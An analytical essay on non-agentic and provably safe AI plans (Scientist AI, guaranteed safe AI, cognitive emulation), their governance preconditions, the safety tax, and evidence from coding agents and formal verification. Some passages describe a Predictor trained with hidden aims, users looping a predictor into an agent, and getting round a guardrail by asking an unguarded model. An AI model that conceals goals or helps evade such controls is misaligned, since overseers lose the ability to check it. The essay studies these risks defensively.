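# What non-agentic and provably safe AI plans assume about governance

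## What do these plans promise, and what do they leave to others?

Several research agendas aim to remove the danger from advanced AI by building something other than the AI agents that leading companies mostly build. An AI agent plans and takes actions over many steps to reach a goal, with little human input. This autonomy is much of why agents are both useful and feared. A capable agent might pursue a goal its makers never intended, or help a user who wants to do enormous harm. A non-agentic AI answers questions or estimates probabilities, but has no goals in the world and cannot act by itself.

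Scientist AI is non-agentic. Guaranteed safe AI lets an agent act as long as a mathematical guarantee covers its actions. Cognitive emulation would confine AI to bounded, human-like steps of reasoning. Each plan aims to make the machine it describes safe, but other people will build machines too, and one bad agent in someone else's data centre might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Laboratory work cannot settle how far each plan relies on governments, companies and rivals to deal with those other machines, which is a separate question from whether the engineering works.

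### The three designs

Scientist AI comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where he is scientific director. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into two parts. A *world model* proposes causal theories that might explain observations, giving more weight to theories that fit the data and can be stated briefly. An *inference machine* takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories. It keeps no memory between queries.

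Bengio and colleagues base their safety case on three ingredients of agency: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They hold that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they fear, so removing one should prevent most ways of losing control. Their design removes goals and limits affordances to reporting a probability. They envision using it to do research, check other AIs' actions and help design safer superintelligence.

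The newest version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is more formal and concentrates on the Predictor, the component that outputs the probabilities. The Predictor's training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", which should lead it to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Its training also never rewards it for what happens in the world after it answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy example of the finished system. A user asks whether a procedure will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before answering the user, the system estimates a 30% chance that releasing that figure would lead to harm, so it withholds the answer.

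The remaining worry is that training might produce a Predictor with hidden aims. For this the 2026 paper has a bound:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

A Predictor is dangerous if its probability of causing a given harm, even behind the guardrail, exceeds a threshold. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any one level of training loss, among all those that random initialisation could produce. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If, for illustration, R were one in a billion and C a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C are both small, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions.

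Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches, Bengio's among them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined it. In these approaches, engineers surround an AI with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, the safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification. The AI itself can remain a black box. One proposed use is a "bioengineering agent" that screens requests for DNA synthesis. Its world model relates molecular structure to disease, and it must verify for each sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. The main programme in the family is Safeguarded AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder that employed Dalrymple when the paper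 appeared. In that programme, the *gatekeeper* is the process that lets a system into use only with a checked proof that it meets its safety specification.

Definition 3.1 of the paper fixes the standard. In plain words, an AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a specification and a verifier jointly produce, and if:

1. the specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation;
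2. the verifier gives a quantitative assurance (a proof, a bound on a probability, or a guarantee that holds in the limit) that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model;
3. the world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

Safety is proved only "with respect to the world model", so the guarantee in reality depends on how accurate that model is. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and a system proved safe stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in ten thousand and n is a thousand, that lower bound is about 90%.

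Every clause of Definition 3.1 is about one system. Other people's agents can enter only through the third condition, as part of the environment. A good world model might well include a hostile agent, and the verifier might prove that the certified system behaves acceptably even when it meets one. That proof would cover only the certified system. The hostile agent has no certificate, and the definition does not require its owner to get one.

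Cognitive emulation is the least formal of the three. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a post from the AI company Conjecture, proposes systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". They would emulate the logic of human thought rather than its neurons. Conjecture calls computation that works although nobody understands why "Magic", and wants designers to keep as little of it as possible and track where it is. To qualify, emulations should be able to replace the people in any arrangement with little change in how it behaves. Capability would then stay in the human range, which laws and institutions have long experience handling. Conjecture admits that this is a slower path to general AI, and compares it to building Deep Blue, a chess program that took a great deal of bespoke human work, rather than the far stronger AlphaZero.

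### A safe system and a safe world

If one of these designs works, it meets a *technical success criterion*, meaning that the system is safe in the sense its designers specified. An *end state* is the broader situation in which the designers would say that the main danger from advanced AI has passed. Conjecture's post refers to "ending the acute risk period", the time during which one badly built or misused AI system could cause an irreversible catastrophe. A safe system can exist for years without ending that period.

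The plans differ in how clearly they separate what they promise from what they leave to others. In Conjecture's plan, the emulations come first, and people then use them to speed up work on epistemology and on alignment methods fit for superintelligence, which would end the period. According to a footnote, a malicious or negligent user could still ruin everything. Dalrymple and colleagues write that solving the technical problems is "not sufficient if the solutions are not globally implemented", and refer readers elsewhere for the politics. The 2026 argument for the Predictor explicitly leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from lack of data or computing power, agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor, and deployments in which several Predictors interact.

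One test separates the two kinds of success. If the design worked as promised, with every proof sound and every assumption about training true, could someone else's agent still cause the catastrophe? If so, the plan can reach its end state only if governments, companies or rivals also act, and what they must do is the plan's *governance precondition*.

The toxin example shows the test on a small scale. The guardrail blocks the answer, so the user puts the same question to a model with no guardrail and gets the recipe. The harm happens even though the Predictor did not fail.

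A safe system's own customers can also turn it into an agent. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described how a user could do this with Scientist AI by asking it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, telling it what happened, and repeating. They propose guardrails, security around the system, and legal rules to prevent this, and they stress that technical measures alone are not enough.

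The engineering still has value. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges, of which about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before engineers had a deeper theory of why bridges stand. The comparison is a good argument for guarantees. It is less helpful for thinking about the end state, because a bad bridge mostly kills the people who cross it, and people in the next town can still trust their own bridge. A sufficiently dangerous AI agent could harm people who never chose to use it.

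### The safety tax

Some people might keep running unsafe agents after a safe design existed because they want to do harm, but the usual reason would be to avoid the *safety tax*. This is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up by using a safer design instead of the strongest available one.

The idea comes from what alignment researchers call the alignment tax. *Alignment tax*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as the additional cost of making an AI aligned, relative to an unaligned one. It credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses in a 2020 talk. People can find ways to *pay* the tax, by persuading individual developers or helping groups coordinate, or they can *reduce* it with better methods. markovial and Dakara expect the actual tax to fall between two extremes. If there were no tax, there would be no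 reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum tax, an aligned system would lose all its performance, leaving only a choice between an unaligned AI and no benefit from AI.

In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the nonprofit LawZero claims that its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That claim is about how well the Predictor predicts, but the safety tax also includes whatever a business would lose by choosing a Predictor over an agent that will write the code and ship it.

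If a safe design costs developers even slightly more than an unsafe one, a technical plan can become a coordination problem. In a toy example, ten developers run unsafe agents, and each developer's agents add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost every developer 1,000 units. Switching to the safe design costs a developer 50 units.

| Who switches | Cost to each developer that switches | Expected loss that each of them avoids |
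|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | 50 | 10 |
| All ten together | 50 | 100 |

A developer that gives up its agents alone pays 50 to avoid an expected loss of 10, so it keeps them. If all ten developers switch together, each still pays 50 but avoids an expected loss of 100. Everybody would be better off, but no developer has an incentive to switch first. This trap exists whenever the tax lies between p × L and N × p × L, where p is the risk that each developer adds, L is what each would lose in a catastrophe, and N is the number of developers. If the tax is lower, developers adopt the safe design without coordinating. If it is higher, even a pact would cost developers more than it saved them, though the public, which would also bear the catastrophe, might badly want one.

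Real developers also disagree about the risk, p. A developer whose estimate is a tenth of its rivals' will refuse a tax that they would readily accept, and its agents will stay in use. Bengio and colleagues observe that some people do regard the risks as insignificant next to the benefits. The remaining risk therefore depends heavily on the developer with the lowest estimate.

### Restraint, outcompeting and resilience

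There are three ways to close the gap between a safe system and an end state. One is *restraint*, which keeps unsafe agents from being built or used, by law, treaty or agreement. In the toy calculation, restraint penalizes the unsafe choice or removes it. Restraint requires a way to check whether others comply. Dalrymple and colleagues think their approach helps here because parties can check a proof certificate without trusting one another, much as mutual verification helped states ratify nuclear treaties. But a certificate covers only the systems a party chooses to show, so finding hidden systems requires other tools. Bengio and colleagues think regulations and treaties can reduce the risk of a rogue system but cannot eliminate it.

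*Outcompeting* means making the safer design so useful or cheap that people choose it without being forced to, which is Christiano's second response taken to its limit. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that some forms of guaranteed safe AI would become cheaper per system over time, because a specification and a verification method, once developed, could be reused for many later systems. But even a 95% market share might not be enough, since the remaining 5% might include the operators who want an agent because it acts, or who want one for harm.

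*Resilience* fits neither of Christiano's responses, because it allows for developers who don't pay the tax. It aims to harden society enough that other people's unsafe agents do only tolerable damage. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes one such application, in which AI would rewrite the world's ageing software and hardware designs in formally verified form, leaving attackers far fewer bugs to exploit. Bengio and colleagues raise a more drastic possibility, that humanity may one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend it against a rogue one. Resilience shifts the governance precondition from AI developers to those who run power grids, water systems and DNA synthesis firms, who would have to adopt the defences before an attack.

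A plan can draw on more than one of these, and progress on one may make another easier. Bengio and colleagues hope that if safe systems can deliver many of the benefits people expect from AI, governments will agree more easily to limit other systems, because they would be giving up less.

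## How much does an AI lose when it is not allowed to act?

Long before there were capable agents to measure, people argued about whether a system that only answers questions could provide most of an agent's benefits. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, promoted the idea of a *tool AI*, a non-agentic system whose answers people check and then carry out themselves. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. A few years later, Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argued in detail that a tool AI could not provide most of an agent's benefits.

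### Branwen's two arguments

Branwen's commercial argument is that customers want results. People who ask for directions want to arrive, and an investor who asks for a stock tip wants to make money. With a tool AI, a person has to act on the answer, which takes time. In high-frequency trading, software buys and sells within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the firm's trading speed, while a rival that removes the overseer doesn't have that limit.

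The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Branwen writes that by around 2007 players increasingly lost through human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and that the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

Branwen's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent. He thinks they will be better than non-agents even at answering questions, because learning involves many choices that an agent can learn to make well. It can choose the data it learns from, use more computation on hard cases, and run the most informative experiment.

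A toy problem illustrates how much such choices can help. Suppose a learner must locate a cutoff between 0 and 1 to within an error ε. If it receives examples at random, it needs roughly 1/ε of them. If it picks each example itself, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that means about ten examples instead of a thousand. Few real problems allow a gain this large, but Branwen also points to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which began by predicting moves in records of human games and became superhuman only after it had played against itself.

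Branwen adds a short proof that the best possible agent can never be worse than the best possible tool, because an agent can always choose not to act, which turns it into a tool. He attaches conditions to this, such as enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help, and concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. The proof doesn't show how large the gap is. A company also has to choose among the systems it can build this year, which may be far from the best possible ones.

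The argument from intelligence is weaker against Scientist AI than it looks, because much of what Branwen counts as action happens inside the computer. Attention mechanisms give some parts of an input more weight than others, and tuning algorithms adjust how fast a network learns. A designer could keep both in a system with no goals in the world. Choosing experiments looks more like agency, but Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions can guide that choice too, without an agent that learns by pursuing rewards.

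The argument is stronger for skills that can only be learned by trial and error. Branwen imagines training a robot arm on records of random movements. Almost none of them would include a successful grip, so the system would have almost nothing to learn from. An agent could try its best guess, improve it and try again. LawZero's Predictor could not learn that way, because its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers.

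### Drexler's reply

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that general intelligence doesn't have to take the form of an agent, and described a world of *comprehensive AI services* instead. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a document is a service in this sense, even if the translator is superhuman. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could keep taking on new tasks without any one system having an open-ended goal. Drexler thought general-purpose agents would then offer "no compelling value".

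Drexler also thinks human oversight is less of a burden than Branwen supposes. He distinguishes participating in AI research from guiding and monitoring it, and holds that people can guide and monitor the work from outside its central loop without slowing it down. In design work, he thinks effective oversight adds value. An architect's client, for example, would presumably want to be consulted before construction begins. He sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI, because a company makes few of them and a day's delay in one may do it almost no harm.

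Branwen and Drexler agree on more than their titles suggest. In a 2018 talk on the website of Effective Altruism, Drexler called agents "useful products", and his report allows for reinforcement learning, the training method that Branwen's argument relies on. They disagree about open-endedness. Branwen expects competitors to merge bounded tasks into systems that pursue a goal without stopping to consult people, because a competitor can gain an advantage by removing any stop. Drexler expects many of the stops to be worth keeping. Each is probably right about some tasks. It is hard to imagine a trading firm benefiting from a human check on every order, or a hospital benefiting from removing the human check on every operation.

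Drexler's reply gives Scientist AI only limited support, because his services are allowed to act as long as the task has an end. A service could design a machine and order the parts, whereas a pure predictor can only estimate whether the machine will work. Even if Drexler is right that bounded services match general agents, a system that is not allowed to act at all could fall far behind both. Guaranteed safe AI, which lets an agent act under a certificate, is closer to what Drexler defends.

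### The human bottleneck

The trading example applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the limits of speeding up part of a process. Suppose a fraction h of the work must pass through a person, and AI does everything else s times faster than before. The whole process then speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows without limit, this approaches 1/h. If a tenth of the work needs a person, no AI can make the whole more than ten times faster. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

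| Share of the work that needs a person (h) | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI does the rest 100 times faster | Upper limit (1/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Suppose a rival's agent also does the human part s times faster. The rival's whole process then speeds up by s, which makes it 1 + h(s − 1) times as fast as the process that keeps the person. With h at 10%, an AI that doubles the speed of work gives the rival an edge of only 10%, while an AI that works a hundred times faster makes the rival almost eleven times as fast. The safety tax on keeping a person involved therefore grows with the speed of the AI, even if the person's share of the original work never changes. A tax that companies readily accept today could become unbearable after a few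 generations of better models.

The tool's disadvantage can be smaller than the calculation suggests. Drexler describes oversight that runs alongside the work or checks a sample of it, which lowers h without removing the person. A company can also hire more reviewers to get more work through, although each decision still takes as long. Customers also pay for more than speed. If the human step catches expensive mistakes, removing it may make the process faster but the results worse.

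### What coding agents have added

Most of the useful measurements come from software, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record every step. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A supervised agent edits files and runs tests while the developer watches. An autonomous agent takes a task, works alone and hands back a finished change. For autocomplete and supervised agents, the study matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as percentages of a developer's earlier output.

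| Output | Gain from autocomplete | Added by supervised agents | Added by autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Software releases | 10% | 20% | – |

The last cell is empty because autonomous agents cannot issue a release themselves. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products that don't use AI. A paid GitHub plan produced no lasting rise in commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, produced a lasting rise of about 23%.

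Added up, these gains roughly suggest that a programmer who gave up agents but kept autocomplete would make about half as many commits as a colleague with every tool, but only about 15% fewer releases. The estimated loss is therefore much smaller when measured by finished products than by activity.

Part of the estimated gap, though, comes from the agents' greater intelligence rather than their freedom to act. The autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022, and the agents of 2025 ran on much better models. Among early adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain rose sharply once a stronger model, Opus 4.5, arrived in late 2025. The fairest test would give two groups of programmers the same model and let it edit files for only one group. Demirer and colleagues did not run that test, and they left out chatbots, the closest thing to a modern tool AI.

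They explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks: extra code helps little if nobody has extra time to review and release it. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In their model, even an infinite supply of code can multiply output at the next stage by no more than

(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ measures how strongly that stage responds to what it receives from the stage before. If θ were 0.5, the limit would be about 1.26, a gain of 26%. This can be much tighter than Amdahl's limit, because the model holds human effort at the later stages fixed. Amdahl's law lets people spend the time they save on whatever work remains.

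### How companies deal with the bottleneck

A company that reaches this limit can hire more reviewers or review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the switch to AI tools, with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months as a baseline.

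Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. He and colleagues attribute growth of about 1.46 times to AI. Other methods gave smaller effects, however, and developers chose when to start using it. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship.

The number of pull requests had more than tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by half. The company closed most of the gap with software. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before, which might mean that human review had been catching less than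 people assumed, or that the damage takes longer to show, since counting undone changes misses many kinds of defect.

This is close to what Branwen predicted, and it happened without anyone deciding to take people out of the loop. The engineers cut h because that was the easiest way to meet their target. A safety plan that relies on people to check an AI's answers must therefore account for customers who gradually stop checking.

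Similar signs appear at organisations that work on AI itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 of them. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, although weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap. Among "fleet operators", a heavily automated group, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review.

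Developers have adopted coding agents quickly. *Agentic Much?* (2026) uses the signatures that these agents often leave in their work to estimate that between 15.85% and 22.60% of 129,134 GitHub projects had adopted one, only months after such agents became common. A revised estimate for February 2026 was 22.20% to 28.66%. Surveys also suggest fast adoption, though they usually ask about AI tools in general. In a 2026 survey cited by He et al., over 70% of developers said they used AI daily. He et al. also note that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who would not adopt the tools.

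According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, laboratories build agents because doing so makes business sense and users want them. Bengio and colleagues add that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems.

### Where acting adds little

In some fields, the prediction itself is what people need. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and permission to act would not improve that prediction. An AI that cannot act loses more at the next step, when somebody has to make a molecule and test it. Even there an agent's advantage may be small, because a three-year clinical trial takes just as long whether a person or an agent orders it. Bengio and colleagues intend Scientist AI largely for research, so they may have picked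 one of the areas where an AI loses less by not acting.

It is also unclear how much the extra output of agents is worth. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had become more common since mid-2025 in four large software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. In a randomised trial that both Demirer's and He's teams cite, experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI, but the trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

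Agents also create problems that somebody has to fix. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) found in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* that after projects adopted coding agents, warnings from automatic code checks rose by about 18% and code complexity by about 35%, even where the gains in speed faded. Failures can be much more sudden, as in 2012, when faulty trading software lost Knight Capital roughly $440 million in about 45 minutes. Branwen uses the case to show that a profitable high-speed trader cannot have many people in its loops. But leaving people out can lead to losses like this one, so a firm that expects to pay for such failures has a reason to keep some people there. How much of the damage it would pay for depends partly on liability law.

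The loss from not acting varies enormously between tasks. It may be close to zero for predicting a protein structure and ruinous for running a trading desk, with coding somewhere in between, so a single figure for the safety tax of Scientist AI would not mean much. Whether Scientist AI can compete with agents depends on how much valuable work would suffer badly if the AI could not act. The speed at which software developers have adopted agents suggests that a good deal of it would.

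### From a predictor to an agent

Karnofsky's defence of tool AI also shows how easily a tool can become an agent. As Branwen quotes him, a tool calculates which action would best serve some aim and displays the result, while an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can always build the tool version because they can separate the calculation from what follows it. But the same separation lets anyone who has the tool replace the display with a few lines of software that carry out the action.

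Bengio and colleagues warn about a loop in which a user carries out each of a predictor's answers and feeds the result back in. This loop restores all three of their ingredients of agency. The predictor supplies the intelligence, the user's question supplies the goal, and the software that carries out the answers supplies the affordances. A running log of earlier steps makes up for the predictor's lack of memory. The user doesn't need to retrain the predictor or understand how it works, and Bengio and colleagues think a user could even create the loop by accident.

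They similarly argue that a language model that has only learned to predict human text has no goals, but that a program wrapped around it can use it to pursue goals. Branwen had thought the risk of agent-like behaviour inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could imitate agents after training only on prediction.

An agent improvised by running a predictor in a loop may be unreliable. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a task needs a hundred steps in a row, the agent finishes about 37% of its tasks. An agent trained on long tasks might notice its errors and recover. But if the predictor improves until each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the improvised agent finishes about 90%. Making a safe predictor more accurate therefore also makes it more useful to anyone who wants to run it in a loop.

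The suggestion to let an AI act might even come from the AI itself. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, describes asking a tool AI for the best realistic plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand. The AI is one of those resources and may be more capable than anything else the user owns, so the best plan might well be to let it act. A predictor with no hidden aims could give that answer simply because it was true.

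The forum comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that this hardly counts against non-agentic designs in particular, since anyone who can build an aligned general AI could probably build a misaligned agent with the same methods. Drexler likewise accepts that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to develop. This is a fair defence of the research, but it does not help with the end state, because it means that every one of these designs leaves people able to build agents from the same technology.

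A company that runs a predictor on its own servers can make it harder for customers to turn it into an agent by limiting how many questions they ask, looking for signs that they are running it in a loop, and screening answers with a guardrail. Those controls stop working once somebody copies the model or builds another from the published method. The people with a reason to turn a predictor into an agent are mostly ordinary users rather than terrorists, including any programmer tired of pasting answers into a terminal and any manager with a target to meet. Restrictions would have to cover these users as well as the rival laboratories that build agents on purpose.

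## What does a mathematical guarantee cost, and is the cost falling?

Guaranteed safe AI avoids much of the loss that comes from forbidding an AI to act, but its proofs and everything they depend on take a lot of work. A guarantee requires modelling the environment, writing the specification, finding the proof, and giving up the performance of systems that nobody can prove safe. Engineers who wanted an AI to run a power grid, for example, would have to reject any controller without a proof, however well it performed. Better AI has mainly reduced the work of finding the proof. It also helps with models and specifications, but people still have to decide whether to believe them. It may not reduce the lost performance at all, because it improves the unproved systems too.

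### Finding the proof

seL4 is the best-known success of formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the machine. Klein and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that about 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, roughly half a working day for each line of code. Nearly half of the proof effort went into tools and methods that others could reuse, and they estimated that a similar kernel would need only about six person-years of proof. The kernel ran about as fast as similar unverified ones.

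The US defence research agency DARPA then tried verified software in real vehicles, in a programme called HACMS. Ammann, who directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, reports in its May 2026 plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack by testers, even on a helicopter. Ammann adds that proof effort has "historically scaled poorly with system size".

Programs that run several processes at once show why size is such a problem. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders. A third process of ten steps raises the number to more than five trillion. A good proof relies on a property that holds in all of these orders, so nobody has to check them one by one, but finding that property can take an expert months.

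Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People then need to trust only the checker, even if whatever found the proof is unreliable. This makes finding proofs an unusually good task for a language model, because if the model makes up a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again.

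For some systems, an AI can look for a compact *certificate* that implies safety. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that keeps falling as the system settles, much as a marble loses energy in a bowl. Suppose a disturbance x halves at every step. The function V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its previous value each time, so one line of algebra proves, for infinitely many possible histories, that the disturbance can never grow beyond its starting size. Nobody could write such a function by hand for a neural network that runs a power grid, but Ammann hopes that an AI could learn one and a small trusted program could check it.

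### How much AI has helped

Automatic provers have improved quickly. On miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, success rates rose from 26% to 63% in about a year, according to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach from early 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by proving theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) cites this as a sign that formal methods have become practical, along with the use of Lean by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what.

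*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested software more directly than contest mathematics does. It gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that the code met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny automates more of the proof than Lean does, which might explain part of the difference. On a separate test of Dafny proofs, success rose from 68% to 96% in a year. The software researcher Martin Kleppmann predicts that AI will make formal verification mainstream (reported in Willison, 2025).

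These are all success rates on fairly small tasks, and they don't show what a verified operating system would cost. A convincing way to measure that would be to repeat a project like seL4 with current AI and add up the working hours and the computing bill. The October 2025 post *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* recommends an estimate of how many AI tokens it would take to verify critical infrastructure, but calls the estimate "napkin math".

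Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested in *Provably Safe AI* (August 2024) that within two years an AI might turn a specification into verified software in an afternoon. At the time, a comparable system might have taken a team a year. In their optimistic scenario, a model released in 2025 would spread widely and the world's software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear". Provers have since improved roughly as they hoped, but the vulnerabilities have not disappeared.

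Part of the reason is that AI has also made it far cheaper to write code that needs a proof. Ammann writes that verification has not kept pace, and cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At seL4's original rate, proving that much code correct would take about 37 person-years. If proofs become ten times cheaper per line while AI writes twenty times as many lines, the total cost of proving it all doubles. ARIA has added £18 million for better tools, including databases of proofs that many AI agents can search and extend at once.

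### Writing the specification

A proof that a program meets its specification is only as useful as the specification. Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer has to realize, without help from the proof checker, that the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

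Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited properties, such as requiring the right credentials to log into a machine. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context. Most commercial interest in AI agents is in tasks far above level 3. Even a rule that a chatbot must never give "harmful" advice would be hard to specify, because whether advice harms anyone depends on who follows it and what happens next. A rough stand-in for harm may also stop working once a capable AI optimises against it, just as exam results become less informative when teachers teach to the exam.

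A bet under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post shows how quickly these difficulties appear, even for a device much simpler than an AI agent. One of their suggested projects was a mechanical lock that provably nobody could pick. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a programmer who maintains a widely used software-testing library, offered odds of up to ten to one that no such lock would exist by the end of 2026, and one of Dalrymple's co-authors took the bet. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, readers then asked whether picking the lock would include using a purpose-built machine, or a robot arm that takes the key from the owner's pocket. The co-author later put the chance of winning below 10% because no relevant project had started, so the low estimate reflects a lack of effort more than any evidence that the lock is impossible.

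AI can help by proposing specifications and looking for surprising cases that they allow. But people must still decide whether a specification captures what they want, unless they are willing to trust the system they are trying to check. Ammann expects that as proofs become automatic, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Amdahl's law also limits the savings. If finding the proof takes 80% of the original work, eliminating that step reduces the total by only a factor of five.

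Specifications can also involve political choices. A controller that balances a power grid might protect hospitals by exposing factories to more risk, and a better prover doesn't help anyone decide how much risk each should bear.

### Proofs about a model of the world

The most serious objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof applies only to a model of the world, not to the world itself, where the danger is. Critics compare it with the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software would run as designed, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that the computer wouldn't fail because of a bad transistor. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a guarantee relative to a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality.

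This objection looks strongest in biology. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that what they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois achieved something impressive by simulating 20 minutes of an unusually simple cell's life. A human body has tens of trillions of far more complicated cells, and a full simulation would also require data on their starting states.

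The defenders reply that the model needs to be accurate but not exact. They call such a model a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen, along with some things that could not. For example, a model can be right that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting what it will be. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* applies this to viruses. Biologists could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a body, by comparing each protein of the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells and checking that no pair would let the virus in.

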